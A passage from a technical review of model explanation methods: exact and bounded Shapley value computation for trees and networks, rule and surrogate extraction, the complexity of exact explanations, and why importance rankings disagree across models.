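Wettenstein and colleagues tested the method on 12 boosted models with 10 to 10,000 trees. On an ordinary processor, it was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The deepest model had 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 52 and up to 48 different inputs on a single path. Explaining 1,000 cases took 0.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 for TreeSHAP. In a separate test, TreeSHAP became numerically unstable beyond a depth of 32, but the new method did not. XGBoost, a widely used library for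 boosted trees, has adopted the new method.

The name "depth-independent" refers only to the work at each node, since deeper trees usually have more nodes. The tests didn't include random forests, although their deep trees should benefit. Because the method computes path-dependent values, two trees that represent the same function can get different scores.

### Provable bounds for networks

A neural network has no leaves to go through one by one, and exact Shapley values are computationally hard to calculate for networks in general. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, instead calculate lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain the exact value:

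1. Put all the subsets in one group.
2. Calculate limits on the network's output for the whole group, by working out the range of values each layer can produce.
3. Multiply these limits by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula to get bounds on the scores.
4. Split the group into subsets that contain a chosen input and subsets that don't, and repeat until the bounds are close enough or meet.

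In the example network, the effect of x1 at (1, 1) is 0 or 1, depending on whether x2 is among the known features. The tightest bounds for the first group are therefore 0 and 1. Splitting on x2 leaves one subset in each group and gives a Shapley value of exactly 0.5. When the network is linear within a group, as often happens in ReLU networks, the method can stop long before it has enumerated every subset.

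They tested it on networks for standard tabular datasets, with 100 background cases and a limit of ten minutes. The table gives median times for three of them. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds differs from the exact value by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Inputs | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | Not reached |
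| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

Full enumeration was faster for up to 20 inputs but ran out of memory beyond that. The largest result came from a network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 blocks. The method found exact scores in 34 seconds despite the 2^64 subsets, because the output was constant across many of them. This test used a baseline of zero, which is easier than averaging over background cases.

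The number of inputs doesn't reliably predict how hard the problem is. The method failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs. The difficulty also depends on the type of network. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact scores took 25 seconds for a plain ReLU network, 199 seconds for a larger one with skip connections and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

An estimate is still faster for most purposes, but a single run doesn't show how accurate it is. On the Auto data, repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to check its accuracy took 351 seconds, longer than computing the exact values. Exact values are also useful for testing the estimators. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP, was more accurate than the original on the three datasets they present.

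### Words as inputs

To explain a language model, researchers treat each word or sentence of the text as an input and mask the ones they leave out. The output must be a single number, such as the score for a positive review or how likely the model is to produce its original answer. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure the effects of 100 adjectives in prompts. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* treats the pieces of a question and an image as inputs.

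A single score for each word can miss how the words interact. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model's positive score is 2 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 0 with neither. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". Both are positive, although each word alone lowers the score.

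Earlier methods for measuring such interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words, and each term changes sign when we mask another word in that combination. Most terms are close to zero, and SPEX finds the large ones without trying every combination by masking words in patterns from error-correcting codes.

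Kang and colleagues masked words at random and tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. The test puts Shapley values at a disadvantage because they give the most weight to very small and very large subsets, while random masking usually leaves about half the words. A poor result shows that the scores don't predict those outputs well, but it doesn't show that they divide the credit wrongly.

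### Trees that imitate a network

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this by about ten times by training boosted trees on the network's responses:

1. Mask random sets of words and record the language model's output for each.
2. Train boosted trees to predict these outputs from which words are present.
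3. Extract the interactions from the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. Refit the sizes of these interactions to the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

Trees suit this task because a tree reaches a combination of three words by splitting on one word at a time. The interactions in language models often have the same structure. When a large combination mattered, the combinations left after removing one word usually mattered too, more than 80% of the time in two tasks.

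Butler and colleagues used film reviews of 256 to 512 words, two question-answering datasets, and images with captions. ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per input, but a 256-word review required 16,384 runs at their largest setting. Boosted trees approximated the models better than random forests did. Butler and colleagues attribute this to boosting, which builds up a sum of effects, while each tree in a forest has to fit the whole function separately.

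Once we have the trees, we can use TreeSHAP to calculate Shapley values for the network. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) does this to measure how much each contributor of training data affects an image generator. It uses interventional TreeSHAP with "everything missing" as the baseline, so the scores don't depend on how the trees are built.

The trees may still imitate the network imperfectly. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct for this using

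Shapley value of the network = Shapley value of the trees + Shapley value of the difference

Thies and colleagues calculate the trees' part exactly and estimate the rest from the same runs of the network. Across 54 datasets, some with thousands of inputs, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. The correction reliably improved the scores of single inputs. For interactions, it can add more random error than it removes, so they recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 inputs.

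It is harder to tell whether the interactions match what people consider relevant. SPEX found interactions that agreed with human annotations on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations list the relevant text without showing which parts work together. They can confirm that SPEX found the right passages, but not the right combinations.

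## Extracting rules and the cost of exact explanations

Importance scores show how much each input matters, but not which combinations of values lead to a prediction. An if-then rule gives such a combination in a form people can check by hand. Researchers have extracted these rules from small networks since at least 1988.

### Searching the weights

The early algorithms treated each hidden unit as a switch that turns on when its weighted sum passes a threshold. Suppose a unit has four yes-or-no inputs and turns on when

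4a + 3b + 3c − 2d > 4.5

To find the unit's rules, we look for combinations of inputs that turn it on regardless of the other inputs. a and b together are enough, because the sum is 5 even in the worst case, when c is absent and d is present. The same is true of a and c. But b and c give only 4 when d is present, so that rule has to be "b and c and not d".

The sign of each weight shows whether a rule should require an input's presence or its absence, so the algorithm only has to choose which inputs to include. That still leaves 2^n combinations for n inputs, which is 16 here and about a million for 20 inputs. The algorithm must then combine the rules of different units. If the output requires three hidden units to be on, and each has ten rules, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations.

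Even if the search finishes, there may be too many rules to read. A unit that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are present has 184,756 rules. Craven and Shavlik report in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that algorithms of this type typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. They preferred "m-of-n" conditions, such as "at least 10 of these 20", which can replace all those rules with one.

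Some researchers used "rule extraction" more loosely, for reading connection weights. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, Kingston, Maier and Lambert trained networks on an artificial time series in which each value depended on three earlier ones. A network with only those three inputs had an error of 0.544, and one with 12 irrelevant inputs as well had an error of 0.542. In the second network, two of the irrelevant inputs had the largest signed sums of weights, about 3.5 each. They concluded, correctly, that a low error doesn't show that a network has learned the right relationship. But the weights may exaggerate the problem here. The two networks' predictions were almost the same, so the large weights may lead to a hidden unit whose output barely changes.

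### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, ignores the weights. It grows a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people read in its place:

1. Run the network on the training cases, and replace the known answers with its predictions.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could most improve the match with the network. The measure is the fraction of cases that reach the leaf, times the fraction of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
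3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach this leaf, add artificial ones. Draw each input at random from its own distribution, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf, and let the network classify the result.
4. Find the best split on a single input, then try to improve it by turning it into an m-of-n condition.
5. Stop splitting a leaf when the network almost certainly gives every case in it the same class. Stop altogether at 15 splits.

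The lower splits of an ordinary tree depend on very little data, and the artificial cases solve this problem. But because TREPAN draws each input separately, it can create impossible cases, as shuffling an input can.

The main test of a surrogate is its fidelity, the percentage of cases on which it agrees with the original model. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* traces this measure to an influential set of four criteria from 1995. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units, and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the data:

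| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

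Trees trained to imitate the network were smaller and more accurate than trees learned from the data alone, although the gain in accuracy on the promoter data was not statistically significant. But the m-of-n splits are harder to read than ordinary ones. The promoter trees had fewer splits than C4.5's but about twice as many conditions.

On the promoter data, the tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, but the two disagreed on 14.3% of cases. With two classes, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right in about 40% of the disagreements. The tree can't explain the network's mistakes in those cases because it predicts the other class.

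Even a surrogate with high fidelity can leave out an input that matters. Suppose we call the example network's output "high" when it is above 1, and the cases are spread evenly over the square. The rule "high if x2 is above 0.5" agrees with the network on 95.8% of cases without using x1. All the errors fall inside the triangle, the only place where x1 matters. Adding the condition that x1 is above 1/12 raises the fidelity to 97.9%. Further splits would follow the sloping boundary more closely but make the tree harder to read.

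### Rules from deep networks

TREPAN needs only a network's predictions, so it works at any depth. Other methods also use the hidden layers, which may already contain useful combinations of the inputs. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes two earlier methods of this kind, DeepRED and a more efficient version called REM-D. Both start from rules about the last hidden layer, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.7 and unit 8 is below 0.2, the patient is ill". They then replace each condition with rules about the layer before, and repeat this until every condition refers to an input.

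The number of rules multiplies as it did in the early searches. If a rule has three conditions and each becomes ten rules, the result is 1,000 rules, and their conditions multiply again at the next layer. The running time can therefore grow exponentially with depth.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid this with ECLAIRE, which handles each hidden layer separately:

1. Grow a tree that predicts the network's answer from the layer's outputs, and turn it into rules.
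2. For each rule, mark the training cases that satisfy all its conditions.
3. Grow a tree that predicts this mark directly from the inputs, and add its rules to the final set.

A rule with three conditions might now become ten rules instead of 1,000. The running time grows only linearly with the number of layers. The table gives the fidelity and the average number of rules on six tasks. The "simple surrogate" is an ordinary tree trained on the network's predictions, without using the hidden layers.

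| Task | Hidden layers | Simple surrogate | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3 | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.2%, 3,337 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical type | 2 | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 |
| Breast cancer, histological type | 2 | 89.3%, 13 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 3 | 85.4%, 58 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 5 | 94.1%, 151 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
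| Letter recognition | 2 | 60.3%, 468 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

The hidden layers clearly helped on XOR, an artificial task with ten inputs. The answer is yes if exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5, so neither input alone helps predict the answer, and an ordinary tree finds no useful first split. Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE gained half a percentage point of fidelity but needed ten times as many rules. On the histological task, 91.3% of the patients belong to one class, so a rule that always predicted that class might agree with the network about as often as any of the three methods.

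Nobody can take in 1,485 rules at once, but we might still read the few that apply to one case. When these contradict each other, ECLAIRE decides by majority vote. Using half the training data roughly halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point, so many of the rules seem to be redundant.

### Rules and single trees from forests

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, so a forest already contains many rules, and the difficulty is choosing a few of them. *SIRUS* (2019) introduces a method that does this for classification and places it in the same family as two earlier methods, RuleFit and Node harvest. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to regression and reports accuracy comparable to that of the best rule algorithms, with much shorter and more stable lists. Stability matters because a list that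 changes with every new sample of data is a poor basis for scientific conclusions.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) instead sacrifices brevity for exactness. Its algorithm turns a forest into the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction for every possible input, so the fidelity is 100%. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), finding this tree is computationally hard, and its depth can reach the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees. Ten trees of depth 3 could therefore require a tree of depth 30, which can have about a billion leaves.

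Many regions of a born-again tree do little to help classify real cases. Pruning simplified the trees considerably on six datasets without making their predictions worse. But a pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, so it becomes an ordinary surrogate.

Whether a small and accurate surrogate exists depends on the model and the permitted splits. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, proved that there are only three possibilities when the splits come from a simple family:

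- Trees with these splits can't approximate the model to every desired accuracy.
- They can, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions of the data.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

The sloping boundary in the example network belongs to the middle case if each split uses one input. A tree needs more steps to separate the data points when they lie closer to the boundary. If there were an empty gap on both sides of the boundary, a fixed number of steps would be enough. The theorem shows whether such trees exist, but not how to find them.

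### Sufficient reasons and minimum changes

A surrogate's rule can be wrong about the original model. The one-split rule for the example network implies that x2 = 0.8 guarantees a high output, but the output is only 0.8 if x1 is 0. An exact guarantee requires a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. At (0.5, 0.8), the only sufficient reason contains both input values.

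Another exact question is what the minimum change is, meaning the smallest number of inputs we must alter to get a different prediction. A rejected loan applicant might find this more useful than a ranking if they can change those inputs.

A forest of three trees with one split each illustrates both. The first tree votes yes if x1 is 1, the second if x2 is 1 and the third if x3 is 1. At (1, 1, 0) the forest predicts yes by two votes to one. The values of x1 and x2 together are a sufficient reason, because two votes are a majority whatever x3 is. Neither value is sufficient alone. The minimum change is one feature, since switching either x1 or x2 to 0 reverses the result.

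We can also count completions, which means fixing some inputs and counting how many combinations of the others give a yes. If we fix only x1 = 1, three of the four combinations do, so the probability of a yes is 75% if all combinations are equally likely.

A prediction can have many sufficient reasons. For the three trees at (1, 1, 1), any two of the three inputs are enough to determine the prediction. With 21 such trees and every input at 1, any 11 inputs are enough, which gives 352,716 different smallest reasons. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) contrasts these with global sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that determine the prediction whatever their values. A model has only one minimal global reason. For the three trees, it contains all three inputs.

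They also describe a simple way to shorten a local reason. We start with all the inputs and go through them one at a time, removing each one that the prediction doesn't need. No input left at the end can be removed, but the result may not be the shortest reason. Suppose a model answers yes if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 both are. At (1, 1, 1), if we try x1 first, we remove it and are left with x2 and x3, although x1 alone would have been enough.

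### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues, whose work on depth came up at the start, used such questions to compare types of model. They asked how the time to answer a question grows with the size of the model, for yes-or-no inputs and answers:

| Question | Single decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
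| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even if we could solve NP-complete ones instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, which is usually harder than finding one.

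Most questions are easy for the linear model because we can sort the inputs by how much each supports the prediction. The top few form the smallest sufficient reason, and changing the top few is the quickest way to reverse the answer. Counting completions is still hard because many different combinations of weights can pass the threshold. Barceló and colleagues also proved that we can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

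In a single tree, the values on a case's path always form a sufficient reason. Finding out whether a shorter one exists is harder. Although each if-then rule is easy to read, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) found that some exact explanations take more computation for sets of these rules than for decision trees.

Networks are hard to explain exactly because ReLU units can compute logical operations. For inputs that are 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x" and relu(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, so an algorithm that could always find exact explanations quickly could also solve the puzzles quickly.

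This takes only a few layers, so the table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To separate them, Barceló and colleagues treated the permitted number of changes as a small separate quantity and limited the number of digits in the weights. They then placed the minimum change question in the W(Maj) hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. The question is no harder than level 10 for networks with 6 layers and at least as hard as level 11 for networks with 36. If each level is harder than the one below, which nobody has proved, the 6-layer networks are strictly easier to explain in this sense.

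This is weaker evidence for the simplicity of the older networks than it may seem. The layer count includes the output layer, so a 6-layer network has five hidden layers. The result doesn't show that one hidden layer is easier than two, or that 6 layers are easier than 7.

### What hardness means for a small network

These results describe the worst case as models grow, so a particular small network can still be easy to explain. Eight yes-or-no inputs have only 256 possible combinations, so a computer can check every sufficient reason by brute force. Twenty inputs have about a million, which is still easy to check.

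Continuous inputs require a different approach, but having few hidden units still helps. Five ReLU units have at most 32 combinations of on and off, and the network is linear within each one. To check a proposed sufficient reason, we can solve one small linear optimisation problem for each combination and see whether the prediction can change. Sixty units have up to 2^60 combinations, and although trained networks seem to have far fewer linear regions than this maximum, we can't count on that for every network.

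A worst-case result also doesn't show that a typical trained network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict difficulty in practice.

### Forests that vote

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied models that combine their parts by voting. The four questions in the table are as hard to answer for a voting forest of simple trees as for a ReLU network. Calculating exact Shapley values for such a forest is also hard, even when the inputs are independent.

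Making the trees smaller doesn't solve the problem. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows why by turning a logic puzzle into a forest. The puzzle has m conditions, each about at most three inputs, such as "x1 or x4 or not x7". For each condition, the forest has one tree that votes yes if the case meets it. Another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the forest answers yes only if the case meets every condition. Deciding whether the forest ever answers yes is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from combining the votes, since each tree needs at most three splits.

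Reducing the number of trees makes exact explanations easier to compute. With k trees of m leaves each, we can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, of which there are at most m^k. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million combinations, while a typical forest of 500 such trees has up to 10^1000. Bassan and colleagues showed that, for a fixed number of trees, we can find the minimum change, check a sufficient reason, count completions and calculate Shapley values for independent inputs in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, as it is for one tree, but we can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous features in polynomial time.

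They suggest that people who need exact explanations should use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This could reduce accuracy, since a forest relies on averaging out the errors of many trees. The number of leaf combinations also grows exponentially with the number of trees, so even five trees with 100 leaves each have ten billion combinations.

For linear models, by contrast, combining just two makes it hard to check a sufficient reason or find the minimum change, and combining five makes finding the smallest sufficient reason as hard as it is for a network. The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly T. One linear model can test whether the sum is at least T and the other whether it is at most T, so both tests pass only if the sum is exactly T.

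A shallow network with two threshold units could make the same test, but subset sum is hard only when the numbers have very many digits. With small whole-number weights, we could solve it quickly by keeping track of the possible sums. The result therefore gives little reason to expect difficulty with a network that has two hidden units and weights of ordinary precision.

### Why TreeSHAP is still fast

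TreeSHAP is consistent with these results, even though it calculates exact Shapley values for large forests in seconds, because it works on averages rather than votes. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that the algorithm can handle each tree separately when the forest averages their outputs. A vote adds a step in which the forest compares the total with a threshold, and after that step the trees' contributions no longer sum to the forest's output.

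The three one-split trees show the difference at (1, 1, 0), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0):

| How the forest combines its trees | Output | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Vote | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Revealing x1 always adds 1/3 to the average. It adds 1 to the vote if we have already revealed x2 and nothing otherwise, so for the vote we have to consider the inputs together. That is easy with three trees, but with hundreds of inputs there may be no fast way to do it.

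Marzouk and colleagues proved that this difference affects how hard Shapley values are to compute. With a single baseline or marginal values, they take polynomial time for trees that predict a number or average their outputs. For voting forests, computing them is NP-hard, even with a baseline of all zeros. Computing conditional Shapley values exactly from a dataset is NP-hard even for one decision tree.

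Users can avoid the problem by explaining the share of trees that vote yes, which is an average. But the share and the winning class can depend on different inputs. Suppose a forest has seven one-split trees, of which four use x1, two use x2 and one uses x3. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values for the share are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. For the winning class they are 1, 0 and 0, because the four trees that use x1 are a majority. The scores for x2 and x3 in the share would mislead a person who only wants to know why the forest predicted yes.

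### Width instead of depth

For networks, width (the number of units in each layer) can matter more than the number of layers. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarised networks, in which every weight and signal between units is −1 or 1. Calculating exact Shapley values for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer. But if we fix the width, the calculation takes polynomial time, even for deep networks.

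We can see why by reading the inputs one at a time. Each unit in the first hidden layer turns on when enough of its inputs have the right value, so we only need to keep a tally for each unit. The final tallies determine everything in the later layers. With 100 inputs and five hidden units, there are about ten billion possible sets of tallies, far fewer than there are subsets of the inputs. Marzouk and colleagues turn this kind of structure into a chain of small arrays, called a tensor train, from which a computer can calculate the Shapley values.

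The size of this chain grows roughly as R^W, where W is the width and R is the largest number of matching inputs that any unit needs to turn on. If R is 5, a width of 5 gives 3,125 combinations, a width of 10 gives about ten million, and a width of 50 gives about 10^35. Adding layers increases the work much more slowly than widening them. If both R and W are small, the calculation stays manageable however many inputs or layers the network has.

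The older ecological networks were narrow as well as shallow, and this result suggests that their narrowness helped more. It doesn't apply to them directly, though, because their weights were ordinary decimal numbers rather than binarised. With decimal weights, exact Shapley values are hard to calculate in the worst case even for a single sigmoid unit with yes-or-no inputs. The older networks' small number of inputs remains the more reliable advantage.

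## Comparing importance rankings across models

Analysts often train a forest and a network on the same data and compare their importance rankings. Inputs at the top of both rankings are more likely to matter in the data and not just in one model. Differences between the rankings could come from the protocols, the functions the models learned, correlations among the inputs, or chance in training.

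### Forests and shallow networks

Harris and Grzes (2019), in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, believed they were the first to compare explanations from these two kinds of model. They scored how much each input mattered to individual predictions. For the forests, they used Epifanio's path measure and their own version of it, which counts only the trees that voted with the majority. They applied both measures to ordinary forests and conditional inference forests. For the networks, they used the size of the gradients and the positive rule of layer-wise relevance propagation.

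Every network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no constants. Harris and Grzes avoided deeper networks because shattered, vanishing or exploding gradients could have corrupted the slopes. For each dataset, they picked 100 cases and explained each one with a separate model trained on all the other cases. They then converted the scores to ranks and averaged the ranks.

The simulations covered four problems at three sizes: 300 cases with 6 inputs, 3,000 with 12, and 1,500 with 30. At each size, class labels were flipped with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

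In the first problem the class was random, so no input was informative. The inputs' average ranks were nearly equal in the networks with 6 and 12 inputs, but the forests ranked some inputs higher on average than others. Harris and Grzes attribute this to the structure of a tree, which has to split on some input at the top. The averaging may also have contributed. All the forests for a dataset had almost the same training cases, so an input that happened to match the random classes would look useful in all of them. The networks also had different random starting weights, which could make their top-ranked inputs vary more. A ranking has a top input even when no input matters, so we should check that a model predicts better than chance before comparing its ranking with another model's.

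In the second problem, the class depended only on whether x1 was above 0.5. The forests ranked x1 first, and the slopes did so perfectly with 30 inputs and almost as well with fewer. Relevance propagation did poorly at all three sizes. Harris and Grzes suggest that it can stay neutral where a tree has to choose, but the missing constants may be a more specific explanation. Without constants, doubling every input of a ReLU network doubles every output, so the predicted class stays the same. The correct class can change, since doubling can move x1 from 0.3 to 0.6, so the network can't learn the correct rule. It can come close by comparing x1 with the average of the other inputs, which is usually near 0.5. This rule would be wrong for about 10% of cases with 6 inputs and 4% with 30.

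The other inputs then do affect the network's output, although they are unrelated to the class. In the simplest network of this kind, x1 has the steepest slope, but the positive rule gives it no relevance when x1 is low, because all its contributions to the predicted class are negative. Harris and Grzes report that adding constants did not significantly change accuracy, but they omit the results.

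In the third problem, the class depended on the sum of two inputs, and every method ranked these two highest, though relevance propagation did so only narrowly. In the fourth, each input had slightly more influence than the one before. The forests recovered this order well, with some errors at 30 inputs, while relevance propagation gave increasingly flat rankings as the noise and the number of inputs grew. In a further test with 10 inputs, relevance propagation clearly showed the correct order using 24 hidden units and 250,000 cases.

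The five real datasets gave mixed results:

| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | Accuracy: forest | Accuracy: conditional forest | Accuracy: network | Agreement between forests and networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 170 | 66 | 91.4% | 89.7% | 85.1% | Weak overall, much better among the top five |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 8 | 54.8% | 56.0% | 56.0% | Good for most ranks |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 20 | 68.1% | 69.9% | 72.6% | Good for slopes, poor for relevance propagation |
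| White wine quality | 4,898 | 12 | 70.9% | 62.4% | 58.8% | Same two main inputs found |
| Phishing websites | 1,353 | 10 | 89.2% | 89.0% | 87.2% | Strong for both network methods |

The models' accuracy didn't reliably indicate whether their importance rankings would agree. On the abalone data, all the forest methods and the slopes ranked the same input first, although no model was right much more than half the time. On the wine data, every method found the two inputs experts named, but relevance propagation didn't rank them highest.

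Harris and Grzes conclude that explanations of forests and shallow networks are most similar on small datasets with informative inputs, when slopes are used to explain the network. But they never applied the same protocol to the forests and the networks, so differences between the explanations may not come from the models.

### The same protocol for every model

Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by calculating Shapley values for every model. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air rather than by truck or ship. They compared logistic regression, boosted trees and a random forest of 300 trees with three networks. Two had one hidden layer, with two units in one and eight in the other, and the third had three hidden layers of 64 units each.

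The models had similar accuracy, from 83.3% for the smallest network to 86.8% for the forest, but relied on different inputs. The destination country and the type of product accounted for much of the importance in logistic regression and the two shallow networks. Quantity, unit price, weight and value accounted for more of it in the deep network and the tree models. The deep network's ranking was therefore closer to the forest's than to those of the shallow networks. We can't attribute this to depth alone, because the deep network also had many more units.

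To check the scores, Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five inputs with their means. This changed the predicted probability by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random inputs. They conclude that the models use different inputs. The test supports this, although it can't confirm the order within the top five. The encoding also affects the ranking, because it spreads the country variable over 38 yes-or-no inputs. Adding up the 38 Shapley values for each shipment before ranking would give a fairer comparison with weight or price.

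*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets, using only cases for which they predicted the same class. In the main experiment, the mean rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression, where 1 means identical rankings. A further experiment added neural networks.

The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the correlation we would expect between the two model types if all the models shared one underlying ranking and differed only by random variation. It is the square root of the product of the two within-type correlations.

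| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Expected with one shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The importance rankings from two networks were barely more similar than those from a network and a tree-based model, so much of the apparent difference between networks and trees could come from variation among the networks. The difference between linear and tree-based models is harder to explain this way.

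Thackshanaramana argues that importance rankings differ mainly because of the type of model, and that training variation explains none of the difference, because XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had perfectly correlated importance scores. But with its default settings, XGBoost uses every case and every input for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model.

The main experiment used slightly different protocols for the models, TreeSHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Predicting the same class is also a weak form of agreement, because one model may give that class a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. Two models with the same output for every possible input would have the same marginal Shapley values.

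Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, found that importance rankings partly agreed across models. On simulated data with two informative inputs out of ten, a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network all ranked those two highest. On data from an Alzheimer's study, all three ranked the same dementia rating first but differed on the inputs after it. The network couldn't handle missing values, so it used only the 737 patients with complete records, while the tree models used all 2,422. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference.

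### Finding the cause of a disagreement

We can measure the effect of the protocol by applying two protocols to the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) did this with six methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions around a case; KernelSHAP; and four methods based on gradients. For a network trained on seven inputs to predict criminal risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated importance rankings for several of the cases. Disagreement was at least as strong for the networks as for logistic regression, and similar for the forest and the boosted trees.

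Plain slopes agreed well with smoothed slopes, and slope times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This part of the disagreement probably arises because only the second pair measures contributions relative to a baseline.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate survey about how to resolve these disagreements, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more. This may produce a model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't help explain an existing model.

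Once the protocol is the same, we can check whether the models learned different functions by comparing their numerical outputs case by case. For some protocols, we also need to compare outputs on artificial cases. The example network and the simpler model 2·x2 agree on every case where x1 equals x2, but plain permutation gives x1 a score above zero only in the network, because they differ on the shuffled cases.

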